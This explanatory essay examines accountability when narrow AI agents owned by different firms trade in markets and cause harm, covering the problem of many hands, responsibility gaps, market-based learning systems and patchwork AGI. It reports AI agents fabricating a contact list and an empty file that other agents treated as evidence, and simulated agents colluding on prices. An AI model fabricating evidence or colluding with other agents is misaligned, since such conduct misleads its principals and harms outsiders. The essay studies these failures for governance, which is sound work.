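# Accountability for intelligence that emerges from markets of narrow AI systems

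## Narrow systems, markets and the meaning of accountability

Accountability in markets of AI systems is the problem of deciding who must explain, who deserves blame and who must pay when several narrow systems with different owners jointly cause harm. Political theorists have argued since 1980 about whom to blame for what large organisations do, and philosophers of technology have argued since 2004 about the same question for learning machines. Both problems arise together in a market of AI systems, because machines do most of the work and the firms behind them share no management.

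Most AI safety research has focused on a single powerful system with one developer who can test it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers another route, called patchwork AGI, in which a network of AI systems has general capability although no system in it is general by itself. Four modest systems working on one routine task are enough to create the accountability problem, whether or not patchwork AGI ever emerges.

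### Components and the markets they work in

A component is one narrow AI system that sells or performs a limited task within a larger collective, such as finding company filings or extracting figures from scanned tables. Today it is usually a language model inside software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, carry it out with a tool and take in the result. A component's deployer is the person or firm that puts it to work and on whose behalf it acts. An orchestrator is a component that splits a task and assigns the parts to other components.

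In an agent market, components with different owners buy, sell and delegate tasks under common rules, which the market operator sets and enforces. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. One organisation may own every agent, several organisations may join under an agreed framework, or agents may meet on the open internet, where there is no central authority. An agent market is the second of these. A firm in the market can read its own logs and shut down its own component, but it cannot read other firms' logs or shut down their components.

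Such markets were still rare in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, and found that organisations ran many agents but seldom connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding tools that start worker agents for sub-tasks. Some parts of such a market already exist, however. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a platform where AI agents post paid jobs for people. One job was to be at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30, holding a cold Pepsi. Some of the platform's users suspect a scam.

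These arrangements are hard to hold to account because of emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of the collective that no component shows alone and nobody specified. Reid and colleagues give a small example from an experiment called the AI Village, where four AI agents were organising an event in mid-2025. One of them, OpenAI's o3, made up a contact list of 93 people and asked another, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real, and the four spent four days searching while people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

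In that case an investigator can at least point to a first mistake. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found failures that had no identifiable first mistake. They built 15 simulated scenarios and ran each many times, holding the agents' roles, prompts and goals fixed and varying only how the agents interacted. Seller agents with no explicit channel for coordination drifted into keeping prices high. Where agents competed for cheap computing time, two of them could end up fast-tracking each other while the rest waited. Warnings in the instructions often failed to stop this when nothing in the environment enforced them. Because the researchers chose the rules of these simulations, the results don't measure how often such failures occur in real markets. They do show that a collective can be unsafe even when every component passes its tests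 individually.

### An invented case: four firms and a financial report

The following case is invented, but its division of labour comes from Tomašev and colleagues, who use the example of a financial report to show how a group of agents can do what no single member can. The owners, the rules and the loss are added here.

Four firms each own one component. Component A, the orchestrator, takes the order, splits the task and writes the final text. Component B searches for news and company filings, C parses documents and extracts figures, and D analyses the figures. The firms trade in an agent market and together sell a report on a manufacturer for $500.

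The manufacturer has filed its annual accounts twice, the second time to correct an overstated revenue figure. All four firms do what their specifications require. B supplies every filing for the period, oldest first. C copies the figures exactly as printed into the market's standard table, which has columns for company, period and amount but none for marking a filing as withdrawn. D does correct arithmetic on whatever table it receives and, where a period appears twice, uses the first entry. It therefore uses the overstated figure and finds healthy growth. A writes a readable summary faithful to that analysis, so the report states that revenue rose when it actually fell. The customer, an investment newsletter, repeats the finding, and readers who have never heard of the four firms buy the shares and lose $10 million.

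Every component met its specification, but no stage checked the output against what the customer wanted overall. Reid and colleagues call this a "task verification gap". A lawyer for the readers would argue that D's rule for duplicates was sloppy, or that A's owner should have bought a check. Both arguments have some merit, but D's owner had published the rule, and A's owner can point to three suppliers who delivered exactly what they advertised.

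### Responsibility, accountability, liability and oversight

Writers on AI often use moral responsibility, accountability, liability and oversight interchangeably, and the invented case shows why that causes trouble. Moral responsibility concerns whether somebody deserves blame for an outcome. Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, who can judge it and impose consequences. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a similar definition, now standard, and calls the party that explains the "actor" and the party that judges the "forum". A court, a regulator or a customer can be a forum. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm. Oversight, as Reid and colleagues define it, means keeping agents' activity visible enough that the humans in charge can interpret it and step in. It has to be in place before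 and during the events, whereas the other three mostly matter afterwards.

*The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) reports a disagreement about whether accountability requires responsibility. One prominent view is that it does. Helen Nissenbaum, in an early study of computing, held that a person can owe an account for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did without being responsible for it. Nissenbaum's view suits a market better, because on the first view a finding that nobody is to blame for the $10 million would also release everybody from explaining it.

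Lechterman also distinguishes two kinds of accountability. A party is accountable to whoever delegated a task to it, on agreed terms, and to anyone it has wronged, under general moral and legal standards. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. The four firms are in the same position. C's owner is accountable to A's owner for every table under a contract, but no contract covers the newsletter's readers. Traders in an agent market could be highly accountable to one another without being accountable to the outsiders who bear the loss.

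### The three conditions for blame

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* sets out three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person's action must be causally connected to the outcome. The person must have known, or been able to consider, the possible consequences, and must have been free to act otherwise, which is often called control. A market weakens all three conditions.

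Under the usual test for causation, a person's act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In the invented case, this test yields too many causes. The report would have been right if B had listed the newest filing first, C had sent a note with the table, D had rejected duplicates, or A had ordered a check. So all four owners meet the test, as does whoever designed the table.

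In a more crowded market, the same test may identify no cause. If A could have hired any of twenty search components that list filings in the same order, the loss would have occurred without B. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this the excuse from alternative cause, and notes that if it excuses one person, it excuses every substitute too, so nobody is responsible. His solution, which comes from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, is to count an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act. This solution matters more in markets than in most settings, because easy substitution is a large part of the reason for having a market. It does not resolve what Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation, in which no step was decisive and many reasonable steps combined badly.

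The relevant knowledge is divided among the owners. B's owner knows that B sends the oldest filing first but not that D keeps the first entry, while D's owner knows what D does but not what B does. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find a similar fragmentation around individual AI agents, whose tools often come from third parties that the European Union's AI Act does not cover, and they argue that communication between agents makes it worse. Thompson argues that officials cannot plead ignorance if their ignorance was negligent, and that negligence requires only that errors of that kind were probable, not that anyone could foresee the particular error. This argument works well against an oil company that rewards its crews for speed, but it is weaker in a new agent market, where nobody yet has a record of which errors are probable. It becomes stronger with each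 failure that becomes public, so a second newsletter case would be harder for the four firms to excuse than the first.

Each owner controls one component, and nobody controls the whole chain. Medsker and Virmani (2026) add in *The accountability vacuum* that autonomous systems act faster than human overseers can intercept them. C's owner might also plead that there was no choice, because the market's table had no column for withdrawn filings. Thompson compares such pleas to that of Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. Having few options reduces a person's responsibility but doesn't remove it. C's owner could have attached a warning, complained to the market operator or left the market, and so had some control, though very little to weigh against $10 million.

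### The problem of many hands

Decades earlier, Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) had named the underlying difficulty the problem of many hands: it is hard to find a responsible person when many people each contribute a little. Thompson wrote about government, where so many officials shape a policy in so many ways that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The usual responses were to hold the person at the top of the hierarchy responsible, or the whole body. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and argued for judging individuals by what they caused and what they could have avoided.

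By 2017 Thompson had conceded a limit to this. Even after an inquiry has blamed every individual as far as the evidence allows, the damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis exceeds the sum of their faults. The four-firm case is similar on a smaller scale, since each of the four omissions might merit a reprimand, but the loss is far out of proportion to all of them combined.

Responsibility is also harder to assign in a market than in a ministry, which has posts with written duties and a senior official who was supposed to know what was going on. The owner of the orchestrator resembles a boss, but A only bought services from B, C and D, and buying a service gives no general right to inspect how the seller works. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) observes that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers. *Operational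 Agency* (2026) considers future platforms where an agent absorbs strategies from thousands of others, each with its own developer and user. The agent's harmful conduct may then not be traceable to any single person's choices.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves, within a formal model of people and AI agents acting together, that the familiar kind of accountability becomes impossible once the agents' autonomy passes a computable threshold. One of the paper's conditions is that responsibility be fully allocated for every type of outcome, which is a strong demand. Societies already treat some losses as accidents for which nobody is responsible. Someone willing to do the same for losses involving AI agents could accept the proof and still hold people accountable for a good deal.

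### The responsibility gap and its four kinds

The problem of many hands can prevent blame even when everyone involved is human. The idea of a responsibility gap entered the debate separately, through machines that learn. A responsibility gap is a harm for which blame seems due although nobody meets the conditions for blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the customary rule that the operator answers for the consequences if a machine works as its maker specified, and the maker answers for them if it does not. For example, someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operating manual marks the point at which control passes from the maker to the operator.

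The rule does not fit learning machines. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own parameters to the building's traffic, and no operator had told it to leave anyone waiting. Matthias contrasts such cases with ordinary bad luck. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely steered Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, when radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, people blame nobody and share the cost.

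In the four-firm case, the customary rule fails even if none of the components learns. Each component worked as specified, so the rule holds the operators responsible. But each operator ran only one component, and the harm came from the combination, for which no one had written operating instructions.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, and that bureaucracies and companies produced such gaps before learning machines did. Matthias's is the culpability gap, in which something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A moral accountability gap exists when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons behind a machine's diagnosis. A public accountability gap is the same problem between citizens and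 the state. For example, an agency that relies on private contractors' software may be unable to say why it refused somebody a benefit. An active responsibility gap exists when the people who design or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

For agent markets, the active responsibility gap may matter most because it comes first in time. None of the four firms thought that checking for withdrawn filings was its task, and all their excuses followed from that. Distinguishing between the gaps also helps avoid declaring the problem solved too early. For example, a fund that repaid the newsletter's readers in full would still leave them without an explanation. Some philosophers deny that such gaps are a real problem, arguing that bridges also collapse without anyone being culpable.

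### The order of the work

An investigator, court or regulator facing the $10 million loss has several tasks, most of which depend on earlier ones. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a sequence from the political scientist Olsen that runs from establishing facts and assigning causes and responsibility, through judging conduct against standards, to sanctions. A market adds a question at the start and more work at the end. The order can vary, since a law that makes somebody pay regardless of fault skips judging their conduct, and a regulator may begin with the last step.

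1. Decide what kind of thing did the harm. It may be only a string of contracts among four owners. If the collective is organised enough to have goals of its own, it may be a further candidate for blame.
2. Reconstruct what happened, from records that four firms keep separately and may not want to share.
3. Divide the causal responsibility, given that a change to any one of the components would have prevented the loss.
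4. Look for fault, either in a particular owner or in the way the whole was put together.
5. Choose who pays, since the readers are out of pocket whether or not anyone was careless.
6. Find a way to make the collective itself answer, if payments by its members leave its behaviour unchanged.
7. Build oversight into the market, so that somebody has the duty and the means to notice a withdrawn filing before the next report goes out.

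## How trade among narrow systems could produce general capability

An investigator deciding what kind of thing caused a harm needs to know roughly how narrow components can do together what none of them can do alone. In the four-firm case, component A splits the task and hires the others. Several researchers have proposed that this can happen without anyone splitting the task. If components pay one another for the chance to act, the payments can determine which one acts next and which ones stay in the system. Experiments since the 1990s show that this works on some hard, well-defined problems. The claim that it could also produce general capability is much broader, and the evidence for it is weaker.

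### The bucket brigade and agoric computing

A learning system that is rewarded only at the end of a long series of steps has to work out which steps helped. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. In 1985 John Holland described a method for it, the bucket brigade, which Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber summarise in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. The system consists of many simple rules, each with a condition, an action and a number that records its strength. Every rule whose condition fits the present situation makes a bid based on its strength. The highest bidders act, and their bids go to the rules that brought about the situation by acting one step earlier. A rule that never receives the reward directly can therefore still gain strength by creating the situations in which other rules earn it. The system replaces rules that run out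 of strength with new ones.

Kwee and colleagues point out that Holland's system did not conserve money, so strength could appear from nowhere. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, add that many rules were active at once and shared any reward. A rule could therefore profit by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action made the result worse.

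*Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) describes a broader system in which programs with different owners charge one another for services. It calls this agoric computing, after the Greek word for a marketplace. The owners of processors and storage would charge the programs that used them. Those programs would pass the cost on to their customers, perhaps with a royalty added, so the final user would pay for everything. A program able to judge results could also hire people for work that needed human knowledge. The system would depend on preventing programs from reading or altering one another's contents without consent.

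They argued that such a market could become intelligent, although it would typically have no goals as a whole. They measured a system's intelligence by the range of goals it can achieve for its users and by how quickly and efficiently it achieves them. By that measure, the computer industry is more intelligent than any person in it. Nearly forty years later, the patchwork AGI hypothesis relies on much the same idea of intelligence.

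### The Hayek machine, step by step

Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, turned the market idea into a learning program with stricter accounts. Its name, the Hayek machine, refers to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no planner can gather all the knowledge scattered across a society but that prices let people act on it anyway. The components are short computer programs, and each has a sum of money. In the version that Baum and Durdanovic describe, a task proceeds through a series of auctions:

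1. Each component calculates what it would do in the present situation and how much the resulting situation would be worth. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
2. The highest bidder wins control and pays its bid to the previous winner. The first winner has no predecessor, so its payment leaves the system and goes to "the world".
3. The winner carries out its action and collects any reward that follows.
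4. If the task is unfinished, there is another auction, and the winner of that one pays the component that has just acted.

Suppose a task takes two steps and earns a reward of 100. One component bids 60, pays it to the world and does the first step. A second component bids 80, pays it to the first and finishes the task for the reward. Each component makes 20, and their combined profit of 40 equals the 100 the world paid out minus the 60 it took in. In a chain of any length, each component's profit is the next bid minus its own, except for the last component, whose profit is the reward minus its own bid. When these profits are added up, the bids in between cancel out, so the total profit is the reward minus the first bid.

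If the reward never comes, the second component loses the 80 it paid, and the first keeps its profit of 20, even if the first did the shoddy work. Over several rounds, components that pay 80 for a bad position go broke, later bids for that position fall, and once they fall below 60 the first component loses money too. The scheme can therefore find the weak step in a chain, but only after the task has been repeated many times and other components have taken the early losses.

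Competition also raises the bids. A rival that can do the second step equally well might offer 90. Its profit would be only 10, and the first component's would rise to 30. Outbidding pushes each bid towards the reward that the position is likely to bring. In Kwee and colleagues' small test maze, every surviving component ended up bidding 100, the reward for reaching the goal.

The population of components also changes. In Baum and Durdanovic's version, a component with more than ten times the standard starting sum creates an altered copy of itself, gives the copy its starting sum and takes a share of its profits. Every component pays a small tax on the computing it does, and the system deletes any component whose money falls below its starting sum. If all trades are voluntary, every asset has an owner and one party's payment is always another's income, these rules are supposed to guarantee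 that a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns from the world.

Baum and Durdanovic tested those conditions by violating them. When a bug or a deliberate change let components create money, the economy quickly learned to exploit it and stopped solving problems. When the tax was too high, the economy collapsed into essentially random programs. They also tried choosing each auction's winner at random, with better odds for higher bids, as some researchers had recommended for Holland's systems. That version never solved problems with more than six blocks.

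### What the Hayek machine achieved

The blocks belong to Blocks World, an old test problem in AI. The version here has four stacks of coloured blocks. The program must copy the colour sequence of the first stack onto the second, moving one block at a time and using the other two stacks as working space. It gets a reward only if it declares the task done and the copy is correct. The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the height of the stack, so trying random moves soon becomes hopeless.

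The best run solved almost 90% of problems with a stack of 200 blocks. The other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried could solve stacks of at most eight blocks. A typical population held a thousand or more components, and hundreds of them acted in turn on a single problem. The components specialised in recognisable roles that nobody had programmed. A few cleared wrongly placed blocks off the second stack, most added correct ones, and some did little except signal that the task was finished.

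In the 200-block runs, the researchers helped the economy by supplying a function that counted how many blocks were already correct. Without it, the economy reached about 50 blocks, still far more than competing methods. The 1996 machine had needed rewards for partial progress. On Rubik's cube, the later version unscrambled about half the cube and then stopped improving, because each further advance required a longer piece of code than random changes were likely to produce.

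Kwee and colleagues had less success when they rebuilt a still later version with a few changes. Their system reliably built stacks of 30 blocks when they wired in five components by hand, but usually stalled at about five blocks when it had to discover its own components. They concluded that keeping such an economy stable "still seems to remain an art". These experiments show that payments alone can organise a long division of labour, but this took favourable conditions and a good deal of tuning.

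### Economy of Minds: the same scheme with language models

Searching for useful programs by random alteration was the bottleneck, and language models largely remove it, since they arrive with skills already in place. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt Baum's scheme on that basis. All the components in one of their economies run on the same language model, whose parameters never change, and they differ only in their written instructions and their accounts. Each has four parts:

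- **Trigger:** an instruction by which the model decides whether the component should compete in the present situation.
- **Policy:** an instruction for what to do if it wins.
- **Bid:** a fixed sum that it offers whenever it competes.
- **Wealth:** its current balance, which changes with every payment.

Payments work as in the Hayek machine. Each winner pays its bid to the previous winner, or to the house if it is the first, and keeps any reward. After each task, every component pays rent. The system deletes components with a negative balance and uses the language model to write replacements. Some replacements vary the instructions of rich components, which the researchers call exploitation. Others are attempts to correct what went wrong with bankrupt ones, which they call exploration.

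In the 200-block experiments, a component recalculated its bid for every situation, so the bid was an estimate of how well things were going. In Economy of Minds, a new component instead receives a permanent bid slightly above the highest rival bid in the first auction it enters, which guarantees it one trial. After that, the price for a step changes only when components with different bids arrive or go broke.

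Qi and colleagues started with deliberately limited components. In mathematics, planners, executors and verifiers could each write only about 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, at a time. In financial research, each component had just one of four tools. The researchers compared the trained economies with several alternatives, including a single component with full access to the task, a group that debated its answers, and methods that evolve agents or programs without a market.

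| Task | Trained economy | Strongest comparison reported |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems, with the model Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% in the best run, 43.9% on average | 51.9%, one component with full access |
| Questions about company filings | 60.0% after 30 training tasks | 50.0%, debating group and an evolutionary method |
| Open-ended scientific questions | 20.0% in the best run, 8.5% on average | 5.0% in the best run, 1.8% on average, evolutionary method |
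| Mapping computations onto an AI chip (energy times delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1, one component with full access |
| Moving data between cloud regions (cost, lower is better) | 657 in the best run, 673 on average | 930, evolutionary coding method |

The mathematics result is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The economy improved greatly from its starting score of 15.9%, but its average run scored below the single component, and only its best run scored higher. The results for company filings are more convincing, with the full system averaging 52.5% in a separate set of comparisons, against 45.0% for the single component.

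Those comparisons also suggest that most of the improvement depends on rewriting and replacing components rather than on trade. With the auction switched off, the average score on company filings fell from 52.5% to 48.0%. It fell to 26.0% without new components based on past failures, and to 33.5% without copies of successful ones. The 4.5-point drop without the auction is small given that the full system's best run was 12.5 points above its average. However, payments still determine which components the system copies and deletes, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the market from selection.

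None of this is general capability, because each domain had its own starting population, its own tools and a score that a computer could calculate. Qi and colleagues go beyond Baum by providing evidence that the mechanism works with the kind of component firms use.

### From services to patchwork AGI

The argument for generality depends on very many services being able to call on one another. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) returned to the theme of the agoric paper and set out a model called Comprehensive AI Services. Drexler proposed thinking about very advanced AI in terms of tasks, rather than as a mind with goals, which is how people usually imagine it. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text. Complicated services can consist of simpler ones, and some services only coordinate others. On this view, general intelligence is the ability to supply a new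 service whenever somebody needs one, and no individual system has to possess it.

Developing AI is a set of tasks, so AI services can automate it one task at a time. Together, the services then get better at producing new services, even though none of them rewrites itself. Drexler expected this to lead eventually to superhuman services in every field, and held that such a system need not behave like a single agent.

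Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but by 2023 a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler kept the overall framework but granted that general agents might be easier to reach than the 2019 report had implied. Drexler also concluded that general ability makes it easier to fill a focused role. A component that extracts figures from tables may therefore contain a model capable of far more, and be narrow only because its instructions, tools and contract confine it to tables.

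Tomašev and colleagues extend the argument from services to AGI, meaning a system that can do any task that people routinely do. In their patchwork AGI hypothesis, components pass each task to whichever of them has the best skills or tools for it, and divide or rephrase tasks that none can manage. This can let a group get around its members' limits, such as how much text a model can take in at once or which databases it can reach. People could be members too. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a collective as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set the objectives and hired a human expert only for a narrow job.

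The argument that trade among narrow systems could produce general capability is mostly economic. The most powerful models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the powerful models become cheap, specialised ones may still be slightly cheaper. Demand then supports a large variety of specialised models, along with orchestrators, the software that directs work to them. General capability could build up slowly as the network gains skills, or arrive abruptly when someone adds a better orchestrator to a network that already has the necessary skills. It might also emerge without an orchestrator, if the models can find one another and buy the skills they lack.

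A developer can't test a patchwork AGI before release, as they could a single model, because nobody releases it. Tomašev and colleagues would recognise one when a network routinely solves tasks that no member could solve alone, over a range of subjects wide enough to count as general. To anticipate this, they would track the hardest tasks that the best groups can handle and how quickly new combinations produce new abilities. They would also look for "intelligence cores", their term for clusters of components that interact constantly and persist over time. Since there may be no clear moment when a patchwork AGI arrives, they suggest watching trends as well as thresholds.

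The central criterion is difficult to apply in an agent market. Somebody would have to test each component alone on the tasks that the group has solved, but the components belong to different firms, which have little reason to allow this. A market operator could map the trading clusters more easily. But ordinary supply chains also involve steady trade, so the operator could use the clusters for little more than deciding where to look.

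### Why the payments miss harm to outsiders

Tomašev and colleagues regard markets as a natural way to align what many agents do together, and combine them with further safeguards. The bucket brigade shows how far prices can achieve this alignment. In the worked example, suppose the second component's action also costs a bystander 150. Both components still make 20. The task has done more harm than good overall, but the accounts show two successes, so the system will copy both components.

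Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in the price. The early designs did not account for externalities. Miller and Drexler wrote that activities inside a computer, unlike those in ordinary economies, need not pollute or affect anything that has not consented. That was a reasonable assumption for programs competing for memory, but it is not true of a component that publishes a financial report. Baum's guarantee fails for a similar reason. It requires everything to have an owner inside the market, and no one was bidding on behalf of the newsletter's readers.

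In the cloud task from *Economy of Minds*, the reward counts only cost savings. According to the project page, components take turns editing a program that sends data from one region to others. The starting program costs about $1,035, and the reward is the fraction of that cost that the new program saves, so a program costing $657 earns about 0.37. It would earn the same reward if it saved the money by slowing down other people's traffic, though this is harmless in a simulator, where there are no other people.

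Selection can do more harm than simple neglect because it can favor careless components. Both Baum's tax and the rent in Economy of Minds put components at a disadvantage when they have costs that bring in no income. Two versions of component D might compete in the four-firm market, with only one checking every table for withdrawn filings. The check costs money, but the customer pays the same $500 either way because the error comes to light only later, if at all. The careful version therefore makes less profit. Over many reports, the market would tend to replace it with the careless one, even though no owner chose carelessness. The readers' loss, 20,000 times the price of the report, would not appear in anyone's accounts.

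The same payments could pass a penalty back to earlier components if someone charged for the harm. If the bystander's loss of 150 were deducted from the reward of 100, the second component would end the round 130 poorer. The first would keep its 20 from that round, but after a few such losses nobody would pay 80 for the position it creates. For this to work, somebody outside the chain must notice the harm, estimate its cost and charge for it while the responsible components are still in the market. Because the correction takes several rounds, it would come too late for a very large harm that happens only once.

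### Will general models or single firms win instead?

This would matter less if markets of narrow systems were a passing phase. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) accepts that services may replace people in many jobs before any single general system exists, but expects unified agents to overtake those services. Ngo argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

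Ngo's main reason is that many tasks don't divide well. To write a critique of Drexler's report, he had to keep an overall impression of it in mind and revise that impression as he wrote, and it is unclear which service would hold the impression. Many tasks also draw on the same mental abilities, so building those abilities once should be more efficient than building them into every service. Whatever coordinates the services also needs a broad understanding of the world, so the coordinator could itself be the general system that Drexler's model was supposed to avoid.

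Drexler answers that a complex task keeps its structure when one system performs all of it, though the structure becomes harder to see. Tomašev and colleagues would add that price decides most purchases, and a general model is wasted on extracting numbers from tables. Qi and colleagues ran a direct test by adding a component with all the tools to their financial economy. It multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single copy, while specialists in searching filings and the web grew to between five and eight copies each. The generalist had more tools and longer instructions, but no more ability, because it ran on the same model as the other components. The test therefore provides little evidence about how a much stronger model would do in such a market.

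Stronger models have arrived quickly. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not reliably do software tasks that take a person three hours. By late 2026, the best ones often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress weakens the part of the hypothesis that relies on single models being too limited, but not the argument from cost. Ngo's point about indivisible tasks also applies to the four-firm case, where the problem was that no component evaluated the report as a whole.

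Another rival is the firm that owns all its components. Miller and Drexler anticipated this, drawing on the economist Ronald Coase's explanation that firms exist because working internally avoids many of the costs of trade, such as advertising, negotiating, keeping accounts and establishing trust. For small tasks, these costs would exceed any benefit of trading, so Miller and Drexler expected computing markets to contain "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". AI may make these islands larger. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents can be copies of one model, exchange information very fast and all report directly to one coordinator, which removes much of the bureaucracy that limits human firms.

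However, a firm cannot easily copy another firm's private data or proprietary tools, and common technical standards lower the cost of buying access to them. The most likely outcome is probably a mixture, in which each firm owns a large team of agents that buys from other firms' teams. Accountability would then be simpler within each team, because one firm gives the orders and holds the records, but it would remain just as hard where teams trade with each other.

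### How much of this trade exists in late 2026

Each of the working economies described above had a single owner. Baum's components and those of Qi and colleagues traded in units that existed only inside the experiment, and no firm stood to lose anything if a component went bankrupt. These experiments show that prices can coordinate components, but they didn't test what happens when each component has a separate owner who can sue, withhold records or leave.

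The best evidence from outside the laboratory is still the consultations by Reid and colleagues, which found few deliberate connections between agents. Such interviews can show that a practice is uncommon, but they don't measure the number or value of transactions. Tomašev and colleagues also write that their proposals concern a future large-scale network, not the present one. Trade between components with different owners therefore appears to be small in late 2026.

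Tomašev and colleagues point to two shared standards, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, that already let agents connect to tools and to one another. They expect the cost of connecting and deploying agents to determine how quickly general capability emerges from the network. While that cost stays high, the network remains sparse and general capability emerges slowly. If it drops close to zero, the network could become dense faster than anyone builds the means to oversee it.

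## Deciding whether the collective is an agent that can be blamed

The newsletter's readers could blame the four owners, the market operator or the collective that the components form. Blaming the collective makes sense only if it is an agent in its own right. If it is, investigators can ask what it knew and decided. Otherwise, they can ask this only about its members and whoever wrote the market's rules.

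*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) argues that a collective must qualify as an agent that can be blamed on grounds other than the fact that nobody else deserves enough blame. Suppose a freak combination of pedestrian movements in a town centre causes a stampede, although the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly. People are hurt and none of these parties is to blame, but that doesn't mean the crowd is.

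### Representation, goals and the capacity to act

The usual grounds for calling a collective an agent come from *Group Agency* (2011), a book by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. An organised collective is a group agent if it has its own representation of its surroundings, has goals, and can act on those surroundings to pursue its goals. The same conditions apply to people, animals and robots. List accepts that even a thermostat can meet them, since it registers the temperature, has a target and switches the heating on.

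Some philosophers have denied that groups have beliefs or goals. Anthony Quinton held that saying the working class is determined to resist a law is an indirect way of saying that most workers are. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List replies that economists explain what firms do, and political scientists what states do, by ascribing beliefs and goals to them, and that these explanations would fail without those beliefs and goals. List argues that this gives us a provisional reason to think they are real, just as we have reason to think gravity is real because our best explanations need it.

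That argument gives no reason to treat a collective as an agent when its behaviour can be explained without doing so. In the four-firm case, the components' specifications and the firms' contracts explain every step that led to the false report, so adding the collective as a fifth agent would explain nothing more.

A group can cooperate or perform well without being a group agent. People who carry a sofa downstairs together share a plan, but each remains a separate agent. In *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), an interview about swarms of AI agents, List described Nicholas Miller's study of multiple-choice exams. Miller invented a student who always gave the most common answer in the class, and this student scored much better on average than the real ones. The invented student had no goals and did nothing. Patchwork AGI could likewise outperform all its components without being an agent.

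### How a court can reach a verdict that most of its judges reject

The best reason to treat some groups as separate agents is that their views can differ from their members' views. List illustrates this with a court of three judges, an example that goes back to Kornhauser and Sager (1986). In a version with two questions, a defendant is liable for breach of contract only if they did a certain act and the contract prohibited it.

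| | Did the defendant do it? | Did the contract prohibit it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them, even though each judge's own views are consistent. This is called the discursive dilemma. To be consistent, the court has to overrule its majority on either a premise or the verdict. Under a premise-based procedure, the judges vote only on the two questions, and the court derives the verdict from the results. It then holds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. If there is a third question, such as whether the contract was valid, each judge can answer no to a different question, and the court can find the defendant liable even though all three judges disagree.

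No democratic group can always follow the majority on every one of several connected issues and keep its judgements consistent. A group that stays consistent has a procedure that gives it positions of its own, and it can act on them. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that having a method of deciding affects who can be blamed. Blaming a random collection of people means blaming each of them, because the collection is just its members. An organised group also has its method of deciding, so blame for the group doesn't automatically pass to any member.

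The investigator can check whether a network of AI components has a method for combining the components' judgements into a position. Voting is such a method, as when three checking components vote to decide whether a report goes out. B, C and D have no such method, because each component passes its output along and nothing combines their judgements.

### What blame requires beyond agency

An animal can be an agent without being to blame for anything, so List, adapting Pettit, adds further conditions for holding an entity responsible. The entity must be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and let those judgements guide what it does. It must also meet the same conditions of knowledge and control that apply to people.

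A company can meet the first condition through an ethics committee or a compliance department. Pettit calls such an entity "conversable", meaning outsiders can challenge its conduct with moral reasons and get a justification back. This ability may come entirely from the people inside it, but List thinks that doesn't matter as long as the company as a whole responds. Others remain unconvinced that collectives can be moral agents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats collective legal agency as less contentious, so a court may hold a collective liable even if philosophers would hesitate to blame it.

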